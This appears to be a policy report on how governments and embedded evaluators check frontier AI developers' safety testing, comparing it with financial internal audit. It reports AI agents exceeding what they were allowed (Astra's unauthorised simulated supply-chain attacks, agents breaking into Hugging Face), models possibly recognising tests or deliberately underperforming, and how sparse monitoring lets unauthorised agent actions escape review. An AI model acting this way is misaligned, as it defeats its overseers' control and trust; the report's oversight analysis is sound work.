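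Scale promised more details within weeks. The American institute's mandate moved towards national security later in 2025. NIST's announcement of the May 2026 agreements describes evaluations by government staff and does not mention Scale or testing once for everyone. The plan does not seem to have become standard practice. CAISI and the British institute have agreed to share research and model testing, but according to Transformer, the system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with their models) for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI.

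Once a model is on sale, a government body can test it without asking the developer for access. In spring 2026, GAO, the congressional audit agency, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok as an ordinary user, and all four gave it information that could help someone carry out an attack, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. Outside experts confirmed that the plans the models produced were viable. Developers can't prepare for a secret test. But GAO ran only one test on each model, so its results don't show how often the safeguards fail. The public also already had the models by the time GAO tested them.

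### The European Union's powers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lets the European Commission assess general-purpose models without the consent of the companies that provide them. Under Article 91, it can require the documents that the Act obliges a provider to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code.

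The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 91 lets the Commission review the developer's tests, and Article 92 lets it run new ones. Together they would also let it request the records of a developer's evaluation and repeat a sample, as an accounting firm does with an invoice test. But the Act doesn't specify when a successful sample would justify the Commission doing less testing itself.

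The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, gives a chief audit executive or head of internal audit as examples of people who could be responsible for assurance about the most serious risks. Signatories must also use qualified independent external evaluators for model evaluations. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one already assessed and for a developer that has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The first exception relies heavily on the developer's judgment, because the developer makes the initial comparison between the two models.

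The Code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Can question the model and read its answers; minimal information about it | A minor update, or a model that poses little serious risk |
| AL2 | Can also see some of the model's internal workings; substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
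| AL3 | Full access to the internal workings and the ability to retrain the model; comprehensive information | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the result |

They believe these levels match the Code's three descriptions of appropriate access ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), but a developer could interpret the Code differently.

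### Why developer-run tests are hard to check

A test score depends heavily on how the developer set up the test. The AI Security Institute lists several ways to improve a model's performance, such as better instructions, extra software tools and further training on similar tasks. The number of attempts also matters. If a model breaks into a network in 10% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who can try ten times has about a 65% chance of getting in at least once. The developer's 10% figure could therefore be accurate but misleading about the danger.

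For this reason, an evaluator can more easily accept a report that a model succeeded than a report that it failed. A transcript can show that the model broke in, but a failure may mean only that the developer gave it poor tools. Engadget reports that the institute treats even its own results on Zero Energy as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

Developers may also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model is slightly more dangerous than the developer's limit allows, but any one version of the test has a 20% chance of putting it below the limit by luck. A developer that tries five independent versions has a

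1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67, or 67%,

chance of getting at least one reassuring result. If it reports only that one, repeating the test may eventually show that the result was lucky, but won't reveal the other four. The developer might not even intend to deceive anyone, since its staff could sincerely believe that the four other versions had faults.

Repeating a test is also less conclusive for an AI model than for an invoice. An invoice either has an approval record or doesn't, but a model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. If the true success rate is 10%, an evaluator that makes 10 attempts has about a 26% chance of seeing a rate of at least 20%. With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. An evaluator that makes only a few attempts therefore can't tell whether a discrepancy comes from luck or a false report. Making more attempts needn't be very expensive. The median run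 of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 50 runs at that price would cost about $8,400, though staff would still have to set them up and read the results.

Limited access makes all of this worse. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators often get days instead of weeks to test a model, and are given information about it that they can't verify. Many can see only the model's answers. If it fails a task, they may be unable to tell whether it couldn't do the task, refused or deliberately did badly. The model's written reasoning can help them tell which, but developers don't always provide it.

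A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a pre-release test in which the institute asked Astra to complete simulated cybersecurity exercises and watched for attacks on targets outside them. The safeguards were off, but no real system was at risk because another AI model simulated everything that happened. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

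The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation of these results. If Astra noticed the simulation in half of the runs and behaved well in all of those, its attack rate in the other half would be about 58%, twice the measured 29.2%. But it might have attacked more readily because it thought nothing was real, in which case 29.2% is too high. Rerunning the test can't settle this, because a developer and a government that use the same recognisable test will get the same result, and both may be wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere.

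Finally, evaluation results can go out of date when a model is updated. In May 2026, a month after its first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version took over the first simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, and completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Some of this improvement may be luck, since a gain at least as large on the first simulation would occur about 18% of the time even if the two versions were equally good at it. But an evaluator who relied on the April result in May would have missed that the newer version could complete a simulation the earlier one had not.

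### What developers can do that institutes can't

Governments still have reason to consider developers' tests despite these difficulties. The developer has unlimited access to its own model, can test it throughout training, and employs the people who know it best. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, Khan (2026) argues that evaluating the most advanced models takes model access, up-to-date methods and the developers' own talent, "none of which the government currently holds". She adds that the government could acquire them.

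The American centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI's proposal would require the centre to evaluate a model before its release, but would let the developer release it if the centre missed the deadline. An institute with a small budget and such a deadline would be under pressure to accept the developer's results simply because it had no time to run its own tests. Auditors under pressure to cut fees are similarly tempted to rely on a company's internal audit.

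The British institute's record suggests that developers' advantage has limits. It found vulnerabilities in models that OpenAI and Anthropic had already tested, and its staff spent five months building Zero Energy. State evaluators can also draw on secret intelligence about how hostile groups operate, which developers generally lack. Hurel and colleagues note that the pace and commercial pressure of AI development can leave developers with blind spots. Google supported their study, which does not cover government regulators, but the point applies to regulators as well.

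A sensible division of labour would have the developer run the high-volume automated tests, which it can do faster and with better access, while the institute focuses on red teaming and on threats the developer doesn't know about. This only works if the institute can check the automated results.

### Logs, reruns and access

The evaluator would first need a complete log of the developer's runs, including abandoned ones. For each run, the log should record the exact version of the model, the instructions, the tools, the number of attempts and the full transcript. Software should create the entries automatically, so that staff can't run five versions of a test and log only one. The evaluator could compare the log with other evidence, such as the developer's computing bills, to look for missing runs. The British institute's testing software, Inspect, is open source, so a developer could use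 it to deliver tests in a form that the institute can easily run.

The evaluator should then choose runs to repeat at random, after the developer has handed over its results. It needs the same version of the model and enough attempts to tell a false report from chance variation. It should also retry some of the failed tasks with better instructions and more tools. If the model's success rate rises from 10% to 40%, the developer recorded its results honestly but didn't try hard enough to get the model to succeed, and the evaluator shouldn't rely on the other failures the developer reported either.

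The evaluator also needs some tasks of its own, because the developer may have trained the model on tasks like the existing ones. The evaluator's tasks should look different from the developer's, to reduce the chance that the model recognises both sets as tests.

To assess a model with significant new capabilities, an evaluator would need a version without safeguards, the model's written reasoning and at least some view of its internal workings. This is roughly AL2, and questioning the model through the public website would not provide it. Developers can reasonably worry that an evaluator will leak secrets or weaken the model's protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions used in other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them.

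Under these conditions, an institute could save substantial time. Suppose it has the 30 days that the American order allows and follows the slower British timings. A light round and a standard round take 28 days, which leaves two for the elevated tier. If the institute can check the developer's automated tests in 5 days instead of spending 14 on its own, it has 11 days for red teaming.

But relying on the developer at the light tier is risky, because a worrying result there prompts the institute to look further. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous capability and the institute accepts them, the deeper work may never begin. The AI Security Institute considers it an open question how well results from one tier predict results from the next. An institute that relies on a developer's automated tests should therefore do some red teaming even when the results look reassuring.

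Like an accounting firm, the evaluator should also make the significant judgements itself, including whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It should state which version of the model its conclusion covers and which changes would invalidate that conclusion, such as further training, new tools or weaker safeguards. After a small change, the evaluator might repeat only the tests that the change could affect, but it would have to start again after a large one.

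## Outside assessors inside AI companies: embedded evaluators and the White House Accord

Government institutes usually test a model from outside the company that built it, sometimes in a few days. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let private assessors work inside, where they can read internal records and question staff. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access comparable to an employee's. Such an evaluator can use the work of the company's internal checkers more easily than a visitor can and is more likely to discover whether that work is any good, but the company still chooses whom to invite.

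### The four layers of the accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The two-page document creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine, although Trump called it morally binding. The signatories agreed to four "layers of controls and audits", which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

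1. The company runs internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as people intend) during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team ensures that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
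4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who run the controls and hears from them and from the internal and external auditors.

The second and third layers cover nearly the same question, but the accord doesn't specify whether an external auditor may use the internal team's tests. The word "independent" doesn't rule this out, because an accounting firm also gives an independent opinion after using some of its client's internal audit work. But accounting firms have rules on how much of that work to use and how to test it. Without such rules, an evaluator could read the internal team's report, test nothing and still claim to have carried out the third layer.

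It is also unclear whether the internal team has to be an internal audit function. The fourth layer mentions internal auditors, which suggests the signatories had something similar in mind. But a developer could give the job to a compliance team that reports to the executive who approves releases. If that team also repaired the controls, it would be testing its own work.

The phrase "as intended" narrows the external assessment too. Suppose a developer's monitoring system reviews one in every 1,000 actions that its AI agents take, chosen at random. An agent that takes 20 unauthorised actions has a

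0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.98, or 98%,

chance of escaping review. An evaluator who asked only whether the system works as intended would find nothing wrong, because the developer intended to review one action in 1,000.

Desai criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of the assessors' work. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from such rules, but anyone can confirm the gaps by reading the two-page accord.

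The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Companies don't write the standards for their own financial audits, and developers who write the rules for their own assessments will be tempted to make them easy.

### METR's access at Anthropic

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague who works on alignment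 risks.

METR's team can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Clubic reports that Anthropic worries about leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details that matter enough to the risk, after an internal check.

Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and the company's practices, but it can require METR to redact passages in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the content. Suppose METR found that a monitoring system missed 30 of 100 staged attacks, and Anthropic redacted the explanation because it would help real attackers. Readers would still learn that the system missed 30 attacks. If Anthropic also redacted the number, METR could warn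 readers that they were missing something important.

These terms are much better than the ones METR used to work under. METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered audits. It had signed confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal assurance that its findings would affect the decision to release a model. The new arrangement largely solves the publication problem, but the terms that Reuters and Clubic describe include no power to delay a release.

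Anthropic plans three tiers of access for its evaluators.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whatever Anthropic provides for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, subject to redactions the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
| Third | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

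SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. New evaluators start with less of both while they show that they can keep secrets and do the work. This is a reasonable precaution, but if an evaluator at this starting level publishes nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it found nothing or Anthropic withheld approval to publish.

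Anthropic seems to have become more generous during the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of them said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved past that position. Anthropic replied that the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. One idea under discussion was to have company employees observe the embedded teams. This might protect secrets, but it would make it hard for anyone to speak frankly to an evaluator.

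### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so the examiners need to be close enough to notice dangerous ones early. Anthropic admits the comparison isn't perfect.

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He said banks get larger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to leave a lot of internal paperwork unread, because it will receive as much as employees do while also designing its own tests. John Strand, who owns another security company, was more impressed that Anthropic had offered this access voluntarily.

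Krell is probably right that six people can't check everything, so they will be tempted to rely on Anthropic's own risk teams. If METR finds an internal review of Anthropic's safeguards convincing and spends its time on something else, it has relied on that review. This could be a good use of their time, since their access should let them repeat some of the internal team's tests. METR says its report will describe the scope, access and limits of its work, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. To judge the result, readers would also need to know which of Anthropic's own checks METR accepted and how many it repeated.

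A larger difference is that METR has none of a bank supervisor's legal powers. It works at Anthropic by invitation, so it can put pressure on the company mainly by publishing.

### Money, other business and bargaining power

In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's AI subsidiary, is leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this first phase. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

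Accounting firms take fees from the companies they audit, so payment alone doesn't rule Accenture out as an assessor. Its other business is the greater worry. Suppose a consultancy earns $10 million a year from evaluating a developer and $100 million from helping clients use the developer's models. If it wrote a harsh report, it could lose both contracts and frighten the clients who pay for the larger one. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Some signatories may compete with Accenture for the work, but their rule is sensible, and Accenture appears to fail it.

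NPR asked Anthropic and Accenture about the conflict for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that don't address it. NPR reported at the time that Accenture's evaluators would have access similar to employees'. By 15 October, METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, and Anthropic said its other partnerships were at an early stage.

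METR says it takes no money from AI companies for its work. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It gets free use of the companies' models, and has disclosed that this and its work on unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Even a well-funded evaluator can't study an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access.

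Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, argue that METR isn't truly independent of Anthropic because both have ties to the AI safety movement. Shared beliefs threaten independence in a different way from business ties. An evaluator who agrees with the company about which risks matter may overlook the same risks the company does, even if it is willing to publish embarrassing findings. Anthropic could make this less likely by also inviting competent evaluators with a different background.

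Anthropic thinks that governments or a dedicated fund should eventually pay for such work. That would remove the pressure that comes from the fee but leave open who chooses the evaluator and how much time it gets. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating the Astra model before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

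### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI later let three people investigate: two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked mainly from OpenAI's internal records and published a detailed report in late August.

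The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, the first lasting two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having considerably worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

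The time needed to read the records helps explain why they did this. If the records contain 60,000 messages and a person needs 30 seconds to read each one, reading them all would take 500 hours. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours, enough for about 29% of the messages.

An investigator can check an AI agent's reading much as an accounting firm checks an internal auditor's. If the agent marks 50,000 messages as unimportant, the investigators can reread 500 of them at random. If one mark in 200 is wrong, they have a

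1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92, or 92%,

chance of finding at least one mistake. They would then know not to trust the agent completely, but about 250 important messages would still be in the pile, and they would have found only a few.

Rereading also can't show whether the company handed over all its records. The investigators could partly test this by comparing OpenAI's records with any that Hugging Face kept of the same events. If Hugging Face recorded activity on a day when OpenAI's logs were empty, the investigators would know something was missing. Evaluators will rarely be able to make such a comparison, because outsiders have no records of most of what happens inside an AI company.

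METR and Redwood analysed raw records instead of accepting OpenAI's finished checks, so the investigation didn't rely on internal audit in the strict sense. But they needed OpenAI's staff to explain the records. Their main technical contact was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

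OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). The company suspected them of telling an outside safety researcher about its models' internal designs. Its security staff examined their phones and found that some of the three had set their messages with this person to disappear, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

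The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job," in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. All three say they received no written explanation. They had been warning colleagues about new model designs that could make AI systems harder to monitor, and Korbak believes OpenAI fired him for raising such concerns.

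The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Disappearing messages could mean that someone was hiding a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI hasn't published what it found, and may be unable to without revealing the designs it wants to protect. Perhaps the researchers did break a rule, but OpenAI would have been more forgiving towards employees who criticized it less.

Whoever is right, the dismissals could make outside assessments less reliable. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. An engineer who knows a test went badly, but doesn't know which conversations with METR are allowed, has good reason to say nothing. Under ISA 610, accounting firms must consider whether anyone restricts what internal auditors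 may tell them, and an embedded evaluator needs to consider the same about the developer's staff.

Clear written rules would help both sides. A developer could list the subjects that employees must not discuss with an evaluator and promise not to punish them for discussing anything else. METR proposed in October that developers allow evaluators to interview staff in private. Private interviews would protect an employee who wants to report a problem, but they would be a larger risk for a company worried about its designs.

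The dispute also shows why Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture could matter. Architecture may be what an assessor most needs to understand as well as what developers most want to keep secret. If a new design made it harder to see what a model is doing, an assessor would need to understand that design to judge the company's monitoring.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported on three weeks they had spent trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. They found several new weaknesses, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire.

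Apollo's terms are the best known. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims:

- training did not encourage the models to work covertly against their developers;
- demanding tests do not provoke them to do so;
- they have not tried it while OpenAI used them internally;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind any such attempt.

OpenAI will give Apollo access to unreleased models, relevant training data, results of earlier evaluations, and behaviour that its monitoring systems have flagged. Apollo will publish two reports that also cover the questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

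Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If there are no logs and OpenAI won't confirm the story, readers learn only that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule keeps rumours out of the report, but it also means Apollo can do little with an honest employee's account of an event that left no record.

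In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes these terms, Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, and he finds this plausible because the accord demands much less.

Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, gives a harsher account. It reports that OpenAI can choose which employees Apollo speaks to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October.

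OpenAI's choice of interviewees may be the most damaging of these limits. If 5 of the 50 people who work on a monitoring system have doubts about it, an evaluator who interviews ten of the 50 at random has about a 69% chance of meeting at least one of the doubters, but may have no chance if the company chooses the ten.

### Confirming the developer's own work

The Frontier Model Forum gives outside assessors several functions. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to confirming the developer's own evaluations, whereas the attempt to defeat OpenAI's monitoring applied an independent method.

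When METR reviewed a pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic gave it the unredacted report and a draft internal review by the company's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. METR says Anthropic also answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR could therefore see both the company's argument and an internal team's criticism of it, much as an accounting firm reads an internal auditor's report.

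This was useful evidence, but METR would have needed to know more before relying on it to reduce its own work. An accounting firm would ask whether the stress-testing team reports to the board, whether its members helped build the safeguards they review, and whether managers can change its conclusions. The team belongs to the second line, however good its criticism, unless it is separate from the managers it examines.

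Outside assessors can sometimes expose a weak argument just by reading the developer's evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI systems automating research. METR criticised, among other things, the sample size, questions and framing of a survey about the use of the model.

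METR needed the report and its supporting evidence for this, but it didn't have to repeat the survey, because an assessor can reject a badly reasoned conclusion by reading it. If the argument had been sound, METR would also have had to check whether the facts behind it were true before accepting the conclusion.

Miles Brundage and others have proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how far the auditor has to trust the company's information. A review based on documents that the company selected would rank below one whose auditor could obtain the underlying records and repeat the tests. Two developers could both claim an "independent assessment" under the accord, but the levels would show readers which assessor had relied mostly on the developer's word.

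### Proposals for a legal requirement

Kokotajlo argues that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be, because evaluators can't secure good terms by themselves. The proposed Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 includes independent audits and security testing of the most advanced systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer*. The signatories of the White House Accord accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

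If Congress copied the four layers into law unchanged, a developer could no longer drop its evaluator, but it could still choose a friendly one, pick which employees the evaluator meets, and let the evaluator repeat the internal team's conclusions. A useful law would have to give the evaluator a right to the internal team's working papers and require the evaluator to disclose how much of that team's work it had used.

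## The cases compared, and the tests an AI developer's internal audit would have to meet

The outsiders in this report differ in how much of a company's own checking they use and what they can do if that checking is wrong.

| Who relies | On what | What they assess first | What they repeat | Who is responsible | Power if the insider is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial auditor | Finished internal audit work | Objectivity, competence and, under ISA 610, method | Some of the tests | The audit firm, for its opinion | Test more, or refuse a clean opinion |
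| Board under the King codes | All the company's assurance providers | Each provider's competence and objectivity on each risk | Whatever the board asks for | The board | Change the plans or the people |
| Federal Reserve | Internal audits, including checks of repairs | Whether internal audit is effective | No minimum | The Federal Reserve, for its supervision | Order repairs and take enforcement action |
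| FDA, at drug makers | A certificate that audits took place | Nothing | Nothing | The FDA, for its inspection | Inspect other records or seek a warrant |
| DCAA | Reports that the supplier agrees to share | Relevance to the supplier's controls | No set amount, but it needs other evidence | DCAA, for its audit | Question costs or report a deficiency |
| EPA | A company's disclosure of its own violation | Whether the disclosure meets the conditions | Spot checks of simple cases | The company for the facts, the EPA for the settlement | Seek the full penalty |
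| Customer with a SOC report | The report of the supplier's outside auditor | Scope, dates and the auditor's standing | Usually nothing | The customer, for its own risk | Question the supplier or leave |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | Internal audits, as a guide to where to look | Whether the audits are impartial and effective | Samples of no fixed size | The certifier, for the certificate | Refuse the certificate |
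| UK AI Security Institute | Very little, since it mostly runs its own tests | No set procedure | No set amount | The institute, for its findings | None in law |
| European Commission | The developer's documents | Whether the documents are sufficient | No set amount | The Commission, for its decision | Demand access and impose fines |
| Evaluator inside an AI company | Internal reviews and records | No common rule | Whatever time and access allow | The evaluator, for its report | Publish, subject to redactions |

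### Power and repetition

Almost all of these outsiders are responsible for their own conclusions, however much of the company's checking they use. Most also find out who did the checking and gather some evidence themselves. The FDA does neither when it accepts a certificate on a routine visit.

The larger difference is that a bank examiner who accepted a bad internal audit can still order the bank to fix the problem, whereas investors may already have acted on an accounting firm's opinion by the time a mistake is found. This may help explain why ISA 610 always requires some reperformance while the Federal Reserve sets no minimum.

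Private AI assessors have less power than either. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the White House Accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. An assessor who works at the company's invitation therefore has a greater need than a bank examiner to repeat the company's tests, and ISA 610 is the better model for that work.

### Why a safety team is usually a control

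AI developers employ people who test their models, and outsiders may hear this work called internal audit. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that people outside corporate governance often use the term for any audit a company carries out on itself.

Under ISA 610, the work of a safety team that tests its own company's models is a control unless the team passes all three tests: objectivity, competence and method. An outside assessor would check whether the control works by asking whether the team tested every model before release, whether it reported bad results, and whether anyone acted on them. If so, the assessor would have reason to think that a dangerous model is less likely to be released, but it couldn't count the team's results as audit evidence in place of its own tests.

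Some safety roles clearly can't qualify as internal audit. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Responsible Scaling Officer implements the policy, approves decisions to develop or release models, and is one of the people to whom staff can report violations. If the officer audited whether the company followed the policy, they would largely be auditing their own decisions. Anthropic has some protection against this, because staff can also report violations to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's conduct.

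Anthropic also promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out the policy, but the policy doesn't specify who does them. An outsider who wanted to use one would first have to find out whether the reviewers work for the officer.

### Competence

An internal audit function at an AI developer needs people who know how to audit, how machine learning works and how attackers break into computer systems. Few people are good at all three, but the function can use different people for each, because the IAASB defines competence for the function as a whole.

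Some audits don't need all of these skills. Gomez and colleagues divide audits into three levels. Audits of a model's behaviour need scarce AI specialists. Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls and incident response, can use established methods from IT and security auditing. Audits of governance rely mainly on interviews, documents and tracing how the company reached a decision. A team of experienced IT auditors might therefore be competent to check who can copy the weights, but not to judge whether a test for bioweapons knowledge is any good. An outsider has to assess the team's competence separately for each kind of work.

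Governance audits are the cheapest of the three, but they can mislead if nobody also checks the systems. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, which had a data breach in 2017. The company had documented its risks and had policies for handling incidents, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only the documents might have found little wrong.

A developer can bring in machine learning and security specialists from outside. Gomez and colleagues think a developer gets the most flexibility by employing its own chief audit executive, who hires specialists for particular audits. They also describe how Monzo, a British bank, started with a fully outsourced internal audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024, so a young company can start internal audits before it has recruited a full team. But someone at the company must know enough about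 AI to notice when a specialist's test was too easy.

Hiring specialists could also use up the supply of independent assessors, which CNBC describes as a handful of small groups. If one of these groups helped a developer's internal auditors test a model and later assessed the company for the public, it would be reviewing its own work. At OpenAI, the research company Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, this work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish what it finds. Someone other than Goodfire should judge whether the debugging worked.

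### Objectivity

The chief audit executive should report to the board, preferably to directors who have no part in running the company. This doesn't guarantee objectivity. Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal audit, and a founder who effectively chooses the directors may also influence it through them.

Shares are a harder problem, because AI developers often pay employees partly in shares. The IAASB's list of financial interests that may threaten an internal auditor's objectivity leaves out pay on the same terms as other employees of similar seniority. That is reasonable at the kitchen equipment wholesaler, where one missing pallet of ovens hardly affects the share price. But an internal auditor with $3 million of shares in an AI developer would lose $150,000 if a finding delayed a major release and reduced the company's value by 5%. The auditor's colleagues may hold just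 as many shares, but this only means they have the same reason to want the release to go ahead.

Anthropic is stricter with the outsiders who review its risk reports. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and everyone above them in their reporting chain must have no financial interest in Anthropic. No employee paid in shares could meet this rule. A developer could pay its internal auditors only in cash, though it might have to pay a lot to attract people who could get shares in another department. If it pays them in shares, an outsider should rely less on their work, particularly on findings that could delay a release.

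Auditors recruited from the safety teams may have to examine tests they designed. The usual remedy is to keep them away from their old work for about a year, but the software that runs the tests may stay in use for much longer, so an auditor who wrote it could still be reviewing their own work in the second year. The developer should also bar auditors from examining anything they built that is still in use.

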